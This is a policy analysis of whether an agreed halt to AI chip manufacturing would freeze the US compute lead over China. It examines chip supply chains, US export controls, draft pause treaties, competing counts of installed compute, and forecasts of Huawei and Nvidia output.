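# Would a halt to AI chip production lock in the US lead over China?

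## What a production halt would stop, and why it favours the United States

Under proposals to pause artificial intelligence (AI), governments would stop the development of more capable systems, usually until researchers know how to control them. Many of these proposals would restrict hardware, because training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips that only a handful of factories can make. The most direct restriction is a production halt, an agreed stop to the manufacture of new AI chips, which governments would enforce at the factories and at the companies that equip them.

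A production halt would leave each country with the AI chips it already has. The United States and its allies have far more of them than China, so a halt might lock in a lead that China hopes to close, and Beijing might refuse to sign for that reason. The strength of this objection depends partly on what the chips are, who makes them, and which kinds of pause would stop production.

### Who makes the chips

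An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations behind AI models, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The American company Nvidia designs the great majority of them. China's best-known accelerators are Huawei's Ascend chips. To add up computing capacity, or compute, analysts convert every type of chip into a common unit, often the Nvidia H100, which performs roughly a thousand trillion operations a second.

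Nvidia sends its designs to a fab, a factory that makes chips by building microscopic circuits on discs of silicon. A speck of dust can ruin the product. A modern fab costs $10 billion to $20 billion, according to *Building the Pause Button*, a guide to the chip supply chain by PauseAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligent AI. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into accelerators.

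The hardest step inside a fab is lithography, in which a machine projects a circuit pattern onto the silicon with light. Shorter wavelengths draw finer patterns, and the finest machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, which cost about $200 million each and contain optics from the German firm Zeiss that probably nobody else could supply. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). A fab can use them to make finer patterns than they are suited to, but this spoils more chips.

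An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it working. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, dominate the HBM market, and the American firm Micron is third.

China has a company at most of these steps, but each of them lags. The lithography firm SMEE cannot make EUV machines. SMIC, the country's leading fab operator, can make 7-nanometre chips, but it does so on DUV machines and loses many chips to defects. Most of the world's accelerators are made on versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which produces smaller circuits. The memory maker CXMT has started producing HBM3, which South Korean suppliers began to ship in 2022. Only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* (late 2026). Huawei's Ascend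 line has also relied on Taiwan. Huawei obtained about 3 million processor dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside chips, from TSMC through a proxy company, in breach of export restrictions. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) equates these with roughly a million H100s.

This geography makes a production halt conceivable, because a few companies perform steps that nobody else can. It also puts nearly all the enforcement sites in the territory of US allies and partners. Inspectors in Taiwan and South Korea could cut off the supply of new accelerators to American companies, but stopping China's own production would require inspectors inside SMIC's fabs.

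### What Washington has barred since 2022

American policy caused part of China's chip shortage. In 2022 the US government, citing national security, introduced export controls on advanced chips bound for China, and a year later it stopped Chinese AI companies from ordering Nvidia's best products through their overseas affiliates, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. The controls on chipmaking machinery have longer-lasting effects than the controls on chips because they limit what China can make for itself. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, and American and Dutch rules now restrict its purchases of DUV machines too. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* attributes SMIC's failure to get past 7 nanometres to these equipment controls.

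Washington has both tightened and loosened its controls on finished chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, said it would consider licences to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming denial (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Exporters must certify, among other things, that American buyers have enough supply and that a third party in the United States has tested the goods, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. China then in effect blocked H200 imports to push its companies towards domestic chips.

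Later steps closed loopholes. Guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company operates; Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) describe it as a clarification of existing rules. On 19 November 2026 Washington restricted remote access, in which a company rents compute in a data centre abroad without owning the chips. Overseas owners of Nvidia hardware now need a licence to lease significant computing power to Chinese companies, and Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that existing leases have 90 days to comply.

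CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* sets out the strategy behind these measures, in which export controls restrict China's chip supply while domestic industrial policy expands America's, widening the gap between them. But the controls are unilateral, and China is free to evade them, wait them out or develop its own chip industry. Under a production halt, China would formally agree to the gap that the controls helped to create.

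### Chips, training runs and data centres

The word "pause" covers several measures that act on different things. To separate them, we can call the compute a country has already installed its stock and the compute it adds each year its flow.

A production halt would stop the supply of new AI chips but leave existing stocks unchanged, apart from wear. Accelerators typically last only a few years, so a long halt would shrink both countries' stocks. A halt would preserve the ratio of American to Chinese compute, but only if the two countries' chips failed at similar rates.

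A cap on training runs limits how much compute a developer may use to train any one model, but lets chip production continue. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause on development in which both sides comply. He assumes that installed compute still doubles every six months, a sixteenfold increase over two years. His test case is Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, under which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. Each side would declare its compute and train only in audited clusters, and inspectors would count chips but not stop either side from adding more.

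A cap on new data centres would limit buildings and power supply. Chipmakers could still sell chips, and owners could replace old accelerators with better ones in existing data centres, so compute would keep growing, but more slowly. Some chips would presumably go to countries outside the cap. Of these measures, only a production halt would directly stop the stock of chips from growing, and the lock-in objection applies fully to it. How far the objection applies to the other measures depends on their details.

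### The MIRI draft: monitor production, ban it as a last resort

The details of a halt matter a great deal, as one draft treaty shows. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would put the United States and China at the head of a coalition and give each of them a veto. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the draft in November 2025. MIRI is a Californian research group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods.

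The draft's main limit is on training, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. It bans every training run above 10^24 FLOP, which would immediately rule out runs as large as the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need advance written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need none. Further training of existing models is capped at 10^23. So that compliance can be checked, the parties would have 120 days to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared and monitored facilities.

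Under Article VI, monitors would follow each new accelerator from the fabrication of its processor and memory through packaging and assembly to its installation in a declared facility. If monitors could not track a plant's output, production there would stop until they could. The coalition's two leading members could also set annual limits on the world's output, high enough to replace ageing chips and allow "modest expansion" for approved uses.

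Scher and colleagues treat a complete ban on making new AI chips as a fallback for the coalition if monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. A ban would leave fewer chips to divert, though inspectors would still have to check that the fabs made something else. Scher and colleagues prefer monitored production mainly because new chips can be valuable in permitted uses, such as running existing models. They also think that the narrow supply chain makes monitoring practical, and that the right to make and own chips gives countries a motive to join. They grant that closing the fabs and destroying the existing chips would lengthen the time a defector needs for a breakout, but they don't think this gain is clearly worth the loss. In a breakout, the defector leaves the agreement and uses its chips at full speed for work the agreement had forbidden.

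The draft's effect on the American lead is less clear than the lock-in objection suggests. Ten thousand H100s running at half their rated speed would reach the training cap of 10^24 FLOP in two to three days, so a country with a million of them could not lawfully train a larger model than a country with ten thousand. Extra chips would still serve more users and help in a breakout. But the cap removes much of the benefit of a larger stock, and Scher and colleagues list among the costs of their plan that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

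Other clauses have the opposite effect. The draft would presume approval for sales of AI chips between parties, but would require both Washington and Beijing to consent to sales of chipmaking machines. It also restricts research that advances chip fabrication or design. Together, these clauses would give China easier access to Nvidia's products than it has had since 2022, but would give the United States a lasting veto over sales of the machines China might use to make replacements. Combined with low annual production limits, they could come close to locking in the US lead without a formal halt.

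PauseAI's guide would let fabs keep producing chips. It treats ASML, TSMC and the memory makers as choke points where governments can learn who has accelerators and attach conditions to their use. It proposes firmware that stops or slows a chip unless its owner holds a valid licence, and an authority to issue the licences.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) go further in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, although their "Compute Pause Button" is also essentially a way to stop training runs above a threshold. They would track EUV machines and HBM equipment and cap the number of accelerators that manufacturers may produce, modelling the caps on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's annual quotas for controlled substances and OPEC's oil output targets. Countries or blocs would hand out the quotas to their own manufacturers. The paper gives the United States, the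 European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as examples, but not China. A quota system that also left China out would let its rivals decide the size of its share, which Beijing might like even less than a freeze that applies to everybody.

### The lock-in argument, step by step

The objection to a production halt runs through four claims to a conclusion:

1. The stock of compute is unequal, and the United States has far more than China.
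2. A production halt would preserve this inequality.
3. The inequality matters, because compute brings power.
4. China would do better without a halt than with one.
5. So China will refuse.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones. A production halt would freeze the stock of chips inside each country's borders, which this figure doesn't measure, because it compares companies and includes the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Both governments would also have to accept any count, and Scher and colleagues expect each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

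Whether a halt preserves the ratio of American to Chinese chips depends on its terms. Owners could still sell, smuggle or lease existing accelerators across borders, and a hidden fab could keep producing. The relevant evidence is the text of the proposals and what is known about smuggling and verification. A halt would also leave fabs intact, so as soon as it ended TSMC could resume production at a scale that SMIC has never reached. Unless the agreement also covered the fabs, China would come out of the pause with a smaller stock of chips and a smaller supply of new ones.

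The evidence that compute brings power consists of strategic argument and models that convert compute into capability. City Journal makes the strategic argument, describing the balance of geopolitical power as "increasingly proxied by the global distribution of AI compute". In the models, each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, so a large compute ratio may produce only a fairly modest lead. The importance of the ratio also depends on what else the agreement forbids. It would matter most if the agreement halted only production, because each side could then use its whole stock of chips for training, and less under a training cap like MIRI's.

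Whether China would do better without a halt is a question for production forecasts, and here the objection is most exposed. Setting wear aside, the compute ratio a year from now is

(US stock + US flow) ÷ (Chinese stock + Chinese flow),

which always lies somewhere between today's ratio of stocks and the coming year's ratio of flows. Suppose the United States has 100 units and China 10. If they add 60 and 10, the ratio falls from 10 to 8, and a halt would have robbed China of that gain. If they add 100 and 5, it rises to about 13, and a halt would have spared China a loss. CFR's forecast points towards the second case. Even on what it considers very aggressive assumptions about Huawei's factories, Huawei's output comes to about 5 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei and Nvidia are only part of each country's supply, so the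 percentages do not settle the matter.

The effect also depends on how long the halt lasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", which accepts a lag in compute while the country spends about ten years catching up in chip production. A halt of two or three years might do little harm to that plan, or even help China if the gap would otherwise have grown. A halt of several decades, the length Scher and colleagues envisage for the agreement they propose, would make the plan unworkable.

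Chinese statements and conduct are the most direct evidence for the prediction that China will refuse. The record of earlier treaties also shows whether weaker parties have signed unequal terms before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) supports a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It acknowledges that critics may call such an agreement unfair, as they do that treaty, for allowing some states to have a dangerous capability and forbidding it to others.

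Even if all four claims hold, Beijing would refuse a halt only if it cared more about its relative position than about anything a halt would give it. Scher and colleagues expect those priorities to change. They judged in 2025 that neither government feared superintelligence enough to stop, but they think leaders who came to believe in even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would become willing to.

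## Counts of installed chips: how unequal the frozen stock would be

Every published count gives the United States several times as much AI compute as China, but the ratios range from about 5 to 1 to about 16 to 1. Much of the spread arises because analysts differ on whether to assign a chip to a country by its location, its owner or its user, and on whether to count smuggled chips. Negotiators of a production halt would have to settle the same questions before any freeze, and their answers could roughly double the ratio.

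### Three published ratios

The lowest estimate of the US lead over China, about 5 to 1, comes from known data centres. In mid-2025 the United States had 74 per cent of global AI computing power and China 14 per cent, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*. These shares match a dataset of AI supercomputers from the research group Epoch AI, which assigns each supercomputer to the country that hosts it. The dataset covers only about 10 to 20 per cent of the world's cluster performance, according to the website *US vs China*. The website uses the same data to calculate a ratio of nearly 8 to 1 for March 2025, with the equivalent of 850,000 H100s in the United States and 110,000 in China. Because these two readings of one dataset differ so much, despite being from about the same time, 5 to 1 is a weak guide to the whole stock.

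In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) put the ratio of US to Chinese compute between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 in April 2026. They define a country's compute as its stock of AI processors weighted by the effectiveness of each, which includes chips outside known clusters. They don't show the calculation, but they say such estimates require the installed base, the capacity of Chinese fabs, legal imports, the smuggling rate and the lifespan of chips. The list omits rented chips, which suggests that the ratio compares chips inside the two countries. Some of the inputs are very uncertain. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the number at about 800,000.

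The highest figure, 16 to 1, comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), but sources disagree about what it measures. ChinaTalk applies it to the leading laboratories on each side. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report relaying the South China Morning Post, describes it as an American advantage over China in compute for training AI. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, makes the broadest claim, that the United States has 16 times China's AI computing power.

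That last version is hard to believe. IFP puts China's total supply at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, so at 16 to 1 the United States alone would need about 74 million. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts worldwide sales from 2022 to 2025 at about 20 million. Even if the world's compute had doubled every six months since then, the rate Gan assumes, the total would have been under 60 million by October 2026. The 16 to 1 ratio therefore probably compares laboratories, or at most training compute.

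The ratio between laboratories could still change during a production halt, because companies can pool existing chips. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* notes that a country can narrow the gap between the leading laboratories by concentrating its compute in one project. Beijing could presumably order that during a halt. Phillips-Robins and Tan's 9 to 12 is the most relevant of the three for the stock that a halt would freeze, although it depends heavily on how many chips China has.

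### Where China's compute comes from

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, and a later count by IFP both divide China's supply into chips it bought legally, smuggled in, made itself or could reach by remote access. ServerNews gives IFP's total and the rented part, and Hindustan Times gives the share of smuggled chips. All numbers below are in millions of H100 equivalents.

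| Source of compute | ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 90 per cent range | IFP, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in China or legally imported | 1.4 | 1.0–1.7 | about 2.7 |
| Smuggled | 0.45 | 0.2–1.3 | about 0.9 |
| Rented abroad | 1.0 | 0.6–1.8 | about 1.0 |
| Total | 2.8 | 1.8–4.8 | 4.6 |

Some of the difference between the totals is real growth over about six months, and IFP's total lies inside ChinaTalk's range. The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. For smuggled and rented chips, ChinaTalk used Monte Carlo simulations, which draw each uncertain input at random many thousands of times and record the spread of results. A single event can shift these estimates. For example, when news broke that Supermicro executives had plotted to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, the median estimate of chips smuggled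 in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

Other estimates of smuggling have equally wide ranges. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In April 2026, Epoch AI made two estimates, one by tracking chips as they leave legitimate supply chains and the other by tracking their resale inside China. Every smuggled chip must pass through both stages, so each estimate is a check on the other. Epoch AI's median estimate was 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a later finding from trade records that is consistent with smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

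Epoch AI calls its 660,000 roughly a third of China's total compute, which puts the total at about 2 million. That is close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China, so Epoch AI's total evidently leaves out rented chips. If the world had 20 million H100 equivalents, everybody else together had about six times as much as China counting rented chips (2.8 million), and about ten times as much counting only the 1.8 million inside China. Phillips-Robins and Tan's range fits these numbers only if rented chips don't count as Chinese.

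A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, also arrived at 2.8 million, by estimating what Chinese users and developers need. It estimates that China's chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and other services would keep 237,000 H100s running constantly, which takes roughly 431,000 because chips in service work only about 55 per cent of the time. Training adds 128,000, for a minimum of about 558,000. The article then assumes that only 20 per cent of the national fleet is running at any moment, and divides 558,000 by 0.2 to get about 2.8 million.

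The two authors worked separately, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the demand-side figure depends mostly on the last assumption. The article gives 10 to 30 per cent as the plausible range for that assumption, and those two values produce totals of 5.6 million and 1.9 million respectively. The demand-side figure therefore rules out very small or very large Chinese stocks, but little else.

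### What an H100 equivalent leaves out

Conversions to H100 equivalents usually count only peak speed. That is reasonable for training, but inference, or running a finished model, depends at least as much on how fast a chip can read its memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 controls. It has about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed, so the roughly 1.5 million H20s that China bought come to about 224,000 H100 equivalents. Yet ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for inference. A treaty that counted only peak speed would therefore understate what China can do with those chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index of inference performance that also includes memory and the connections between chips.

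The error probably runs the other way for China's own chips. Epoch AI rates Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, at about half an H100 on paper, and nobody outside China has thoroughly tested how much of the rated speed Huawei's hardware and software deliver. Chinese chips are also harder to gather in large numbers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the American site it ranks as the world's largest.

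Chinese bodies publish totals in a different unit, the exaFLOPS, which is a billion billion operations a second. Liu Wenqiang of the China Center for Information Industry Development put the country's AI computing power at 2,592 exaFLOPS at the end of September 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a Bulgarian report from a conference in Hunan. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* describes a study by the research company IDC and the server maker Inspur that projected almost the same figure for the year.

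Converting Liu's total to H100s depends on the arithmetic precision used to measure it, which neither report gives. An H100 does about one thousandth of an exaFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice that in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise. Liu's total therefore equals about 2.6 million H100s if it was measured in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 1.3 million if it was measured in 8-bit. The higher figure is close to IFP's count of domestic and legally imported chips, without the smuggled and rented ones. The match may be a coincidence, but one would also expect it if Chinese officials left smuggled chips out of a public total.

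Negotiators would also have to decide which chips count as AI accelerators. Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 for AI work, according to 80,000 Hours. Nvidia makes these cards for gaming and design, and they fall just under the limits in the export rules. A definition borrowed from those rules would leave them out of the frozen stock, which would benefit China.

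### Location, ownership and use

American companies own most of the chips in American data centres. Five hyperscalers, the giant cloud and internet companies, own over two-thirds of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI data published in April 2026. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that America's tech giants each have more advanced chips than all their Chinese competitors combined. But American companies also run data centres in Europe, Asia and the Gulf, and their chips there would count as American by ownership but not by location.

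The chips China rents are harder to assign to a country. About 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites with likely Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, in southern Malaysia, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. DayOne runs two of them, and Bridge Data Centres, which is backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital, runs the third. These chips are in Malaysia and belong to the operators or their suppliers, but they are used mostly by Chinese tenants. Most of the rest of the compute is on the Indonesian island of Batam, at a site owned by the American company Oracle. Counting American chips by owner and Chinese chips by user would count the Batam chips twice.

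According to Hindustan Times, a large number of H200s are in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing has in effect blocked their import to the mainland. They are on Chinese territory, but they add nothing to China's compute until Beijing lets them through.

A count by location leaves allied and Gulf data centres out of both national stocks. In mid-2025, about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute was outside the United States and China. A production halt would leave it there, and the two governments would probably disagree about which side it belonged to. Beijing could reasonably ask to count these chips as American, because most are American designs and Washington controls exports of the best ones. Washington could answer that France or the United Arab Emirates decides for itself who uses its data centres, and that Gulf operators have had Chinese customers. Counting all 12 per cent as American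 would raise the mid-2025 US-to-China ratio from about 5 to 1 to about 6 to 1.

### The November 2026 rules on rented chips

The US government could have restricted remote access much earlier by attaching conditions to chip exports, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suspected that it held back on purpose. Renting let the government see what Chinese technology companies were doing, kept customers for American suppliers and gave the government something it could withhold later.

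The rule that BIS finally issued requires a licence once a data centre abroad gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s, according to ChinaTalk. The rule also covers middlemen who knowingly serve such companies. If a data centre will not answer questions about its customers, BIS may treat it as a possible violator. BIS will review licence requests one by one and has published no criteria.

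To curb smuggling, the same rule now requires exporters to get a licence to ship any advanced AI chip to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the shipments every month.

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia. BIS regulates exports, and as the Carnegie Endowment explained, a chip sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even when the buyer's parent is foreign. The rule also exempts compute that customers use only for commercial recommender systems, which pick the next video or advertisement. That exemption could be large, because DayOne gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, and ChinaTalk takes that company to be ByteDance. BIS will decide how broadly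 to read the exemption.

Early signs suggest the rule is partly working. Data centres in Asia have spare capacity, and the Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that remote access "has been curtailed", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, though he was defending his own government's policy. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot's major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute, according to a person familiar with the company.

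ChinaTalk estimates that the rented chips make up about a fifth of all Chinese compute but a third of what China can use to train the most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. Their share of training compute is higher because they sit in larger clusters than China's domestic chips. In ChinaTalk's model, every further 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule cuts off would delay China's frontier compute by a little more than a month by the end of 2028.

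A production halt would make that loss harder to repair. Today a Chinese company that loses its lease in Johor can order more Ascend chips and may eventually get them. Under a halt, it could only buy or borrow from the existing stock in China, while the chips in Johor went to other customers. The rule therefore gives Washington some control over China's frozen share even after both sides have signed, unless the agreement protects the leases.

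### One stock of chips, several ratios

Suppose that the United States has 100 units of compute and China 10, counting everything China can use. According to IFP figures reported by Hindustan Times, nearly a quarter of China's supply is rented (about 2.4 units) and a further fifth is smuggled (about 2 units). If the United States holds 74 per cent of global compute and the rest of the world 12 per cent, the rest of the world has about 16 units, including the chips that China rents.

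| Chinese chips that count | Chinese units | US chips alone | US chips plus the rest of the world's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All supply | 10 | 10 to 1 | about 11 to 1 |
| All except rented | 7.6 | about 13 to 1 | about 15 to 1 |
| All except rented and smuggled | 5.6 | about 18 to 1 | about 21 to 1 |

To avoid double counting, the first row subtracts China's rented chips from the rest of the world's total. The last row leaves smuggled chips out of both sides' stocks, as if, for example, inspectors had destroyed them. For frontier training alone, China rents a third of its usable compute, so losing the leases would raise the ratio from 10:1 to 15:1.

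However, the 10 to 1 ratio may understate China's share. If it covers only chips inside China, as Phillips-Robins and Tan's list of inputs suggests, the rented chips would have to be added. That would raise China's 10 units to about 13 and lower the ratio to between 7 and 8 to 1. The ratio for the same chips could therefore be below 8 to 1 or above 20 to 1, depending on what the parties agree to count.

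Each government would favour a different rule. Washington would argue that smuggled chips are contraband and that rented ones were never China's. Beijing would want to keep the chips it has and secure its leases, or get something in return for giving them up. To keep the smuggled chips legally, it would have to declare them, which would reveal to American prosecutors which companies had them. Hiding them would breach the agreement from the first day and might give Washington a reason to doubt every other number China reported.

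The American side would have trouble producing its own figures. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what percentage of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, has proposed that US intelligence agencies estimate the ratio once a year. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that the agencies are poorly suited to this kind of commercial intelligence, and that a mistake in an annual estimate would distort a year of export decisions. Negotiators of a production halt would set the baseline only once, so a mistake in it could last as long as the halt.

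## Production forecasts: whether the gap would widen or close without a halt

To judge a production halt, Beijing would have to compare today's ratio of American to Chinese chip stocks, which a halt would freeze, with the ratio it could expect if both countries kept making chips. Continued production would move that ratio towards the ratio of American to Chinese additions. A halt would therefore leave China relatively better off if the ratio of additions would have been higher than today's ratio of stocks, and worse off if it would have been lower.

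The additions are cumulative, so China could have one very good year near the end of the period and still finish further behind than it started if that year's gains don't offset the losses from earlier bad years.

If the United States has 10 times as much compute as China, the ratio stays the same when China adds 10 per cent as much compute as the United States. China would need to add 12.5 per cent as much if the ratio is 8 to 1, but only 5 per cent if it is 20 to 1, which is roughly the ratio when China's rented and smuggled chips are excluded. Excluding those chips therefore makes the lead that a halt would lock in look larger, but it also lowers the share that Chinese factories would have to exceed to narrow the lead without a halt.

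### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

CFR calculated that Huawei would produce well under 10 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, with the share falling to 2 per cent in 2027, even in the more generous of its two scenarios. In that scenario Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Nvidia starts from 4.5 million and increases output by 50 per cent a year, which is slower growth than in 2025. Huawei's share falls despite a fivefold rise in its volume because Nvidia keeps moving to much more powerful chips, while Huawei's new chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has less raw computing power than the older 910C. The other scenario halves Huawei's volumes, and its share drops to 1 per cent by 2027.

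In December 2025, CFR called 800,000 chips a very aggressive assumption. Epoch AI has since estimated that Huawei made about that many in 2025, so the generous scenario was roughly right about volume. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascends and 5.9 million Nvidia chips. Weighted for performance, Huawei's output would be 880,000 H100 equivalents, just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. At the extreme of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share would be 6 per cent.

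Even that 4 per cent depends on memory that Huawei may not be able to get again. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower, ordinary memory, and the rest use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before American controls took effect or obtained through smugglers. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028, when Huawei would make about 1 million H100 equivalents and Nvidia nearly 100 million. This estimate is closer to a floor than a forecast because it leaves out smuggled HBM and chips with ordinary memory.

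| Year and scenario | Source | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | Nvidia's output to Huawei's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, generous volumes | CFR | 4% | 25 to 1 |
| 2027, generous volumes | CFR | 2% | 50 to 1 |
| 2026, all sources of memory | Epoch AI | under 4% | 26 to 1 |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | Epoch AI | about 1% | about 100 to 1 |
| 2028, plus smuggled HBM at ten times the domestic supply | Epoch AI | about 11% | about 9 to 1 |
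| 2030, optimistic Chinese expansion, Nvidia still at its 2028 output | Epoch AI | 12–18% | 6–8 to 1 |

Only the last two rows exceed 10 per cent. Epoch AI considers the smuggling scenario implausible because it would require more than $40 billion worth of memory in one year.

Huawei and Nvidia are only proxies for their countries, and the rest of each industry could change the answer. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of China's domestic AI compute production, which would make the Chinese total for 2026 about 1.1 million H100 equivalents. CFR estimates that Google's own accelerators came to about a third of Nvidia's computing power in 2025. If that still holds and about three-quarters of the output stays in the United States, in line with the country's share of the world's compute in mid-2025, the United States would add about 23 million H100 equivalents in 2026.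 China would need 2.3 million to keep the ratio at 10 to 1, so it would have to import or smuggle about 1.2 million in a single year, more than the Institute for Progress's estimate of all the smuggled chips in China.

Legal imports could close that distance much faster than Huawei can. CFR estimated that 3 million H200s sold to China in 2026 would equal about 9 per cent of Nvidia's output of computing power that year. Together with Huawei's 4 per cent, a generous estimate, that would take China past the break-even share, and a halt at the start of 2026 would have denied it the gain. The effect would fade quickly. Sales of 4.5 million H200s in 2027 would equal only 3 per cent of Nvidia's output, because its other chips would have improved. Beijing has admitted the H200 only in capped quantities, so sales have fallen far short of the scale at which a halt would have left China worse off.

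### What holds Chinese production back

China has trouble making the processors and the memory for AI accelerators. SMIC makes the processors, and its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process this decade without EUV machines.

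Making bigger chips is one way around this, but a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70 per cent of the 137-square-millimetre phone processors on a wafer work, the same density of defects would leave only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre chips working. That seems to be why Huawei's Ascend 950 uses two pieces of silicon of about 400 square millimetres, where the 910C used two of about 665.

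Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that its capacity at 7 nanometres and below would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, and that SMIC would soon stop being the bottleneck for Ascend chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, SMIC wants a fivefold increase over two years to 100,000 wafers a month, and then half a million by 2030. The fivefold increase implies a starting point of about 20,000, less than half of SemiAnalysis's figure for the end of 2025. If SemiAnalysis is right that Huawei needs at most 20,000 wafers a month in its baseline, even the lower figure would be just about enough for now, if SMIC reserved nearly all of it for Ascend chips.

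Memory is the tighter limit at present. A fifth of CXMT's HBM3 is usable, and the company is about to start limited production of the next version, HBM3E. People familiar with its plans put the HBM3E yield, the share of output that meets specification, at 20 to 30 per cent, against around 70 per cent at SK Hynix, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. One of them said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. CXMT is going ahead because Chinese chip designers cannot get enough memory at prices they find acceptable. Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers have raised their own prices by 20 to 50 per cent as memory costs rose.

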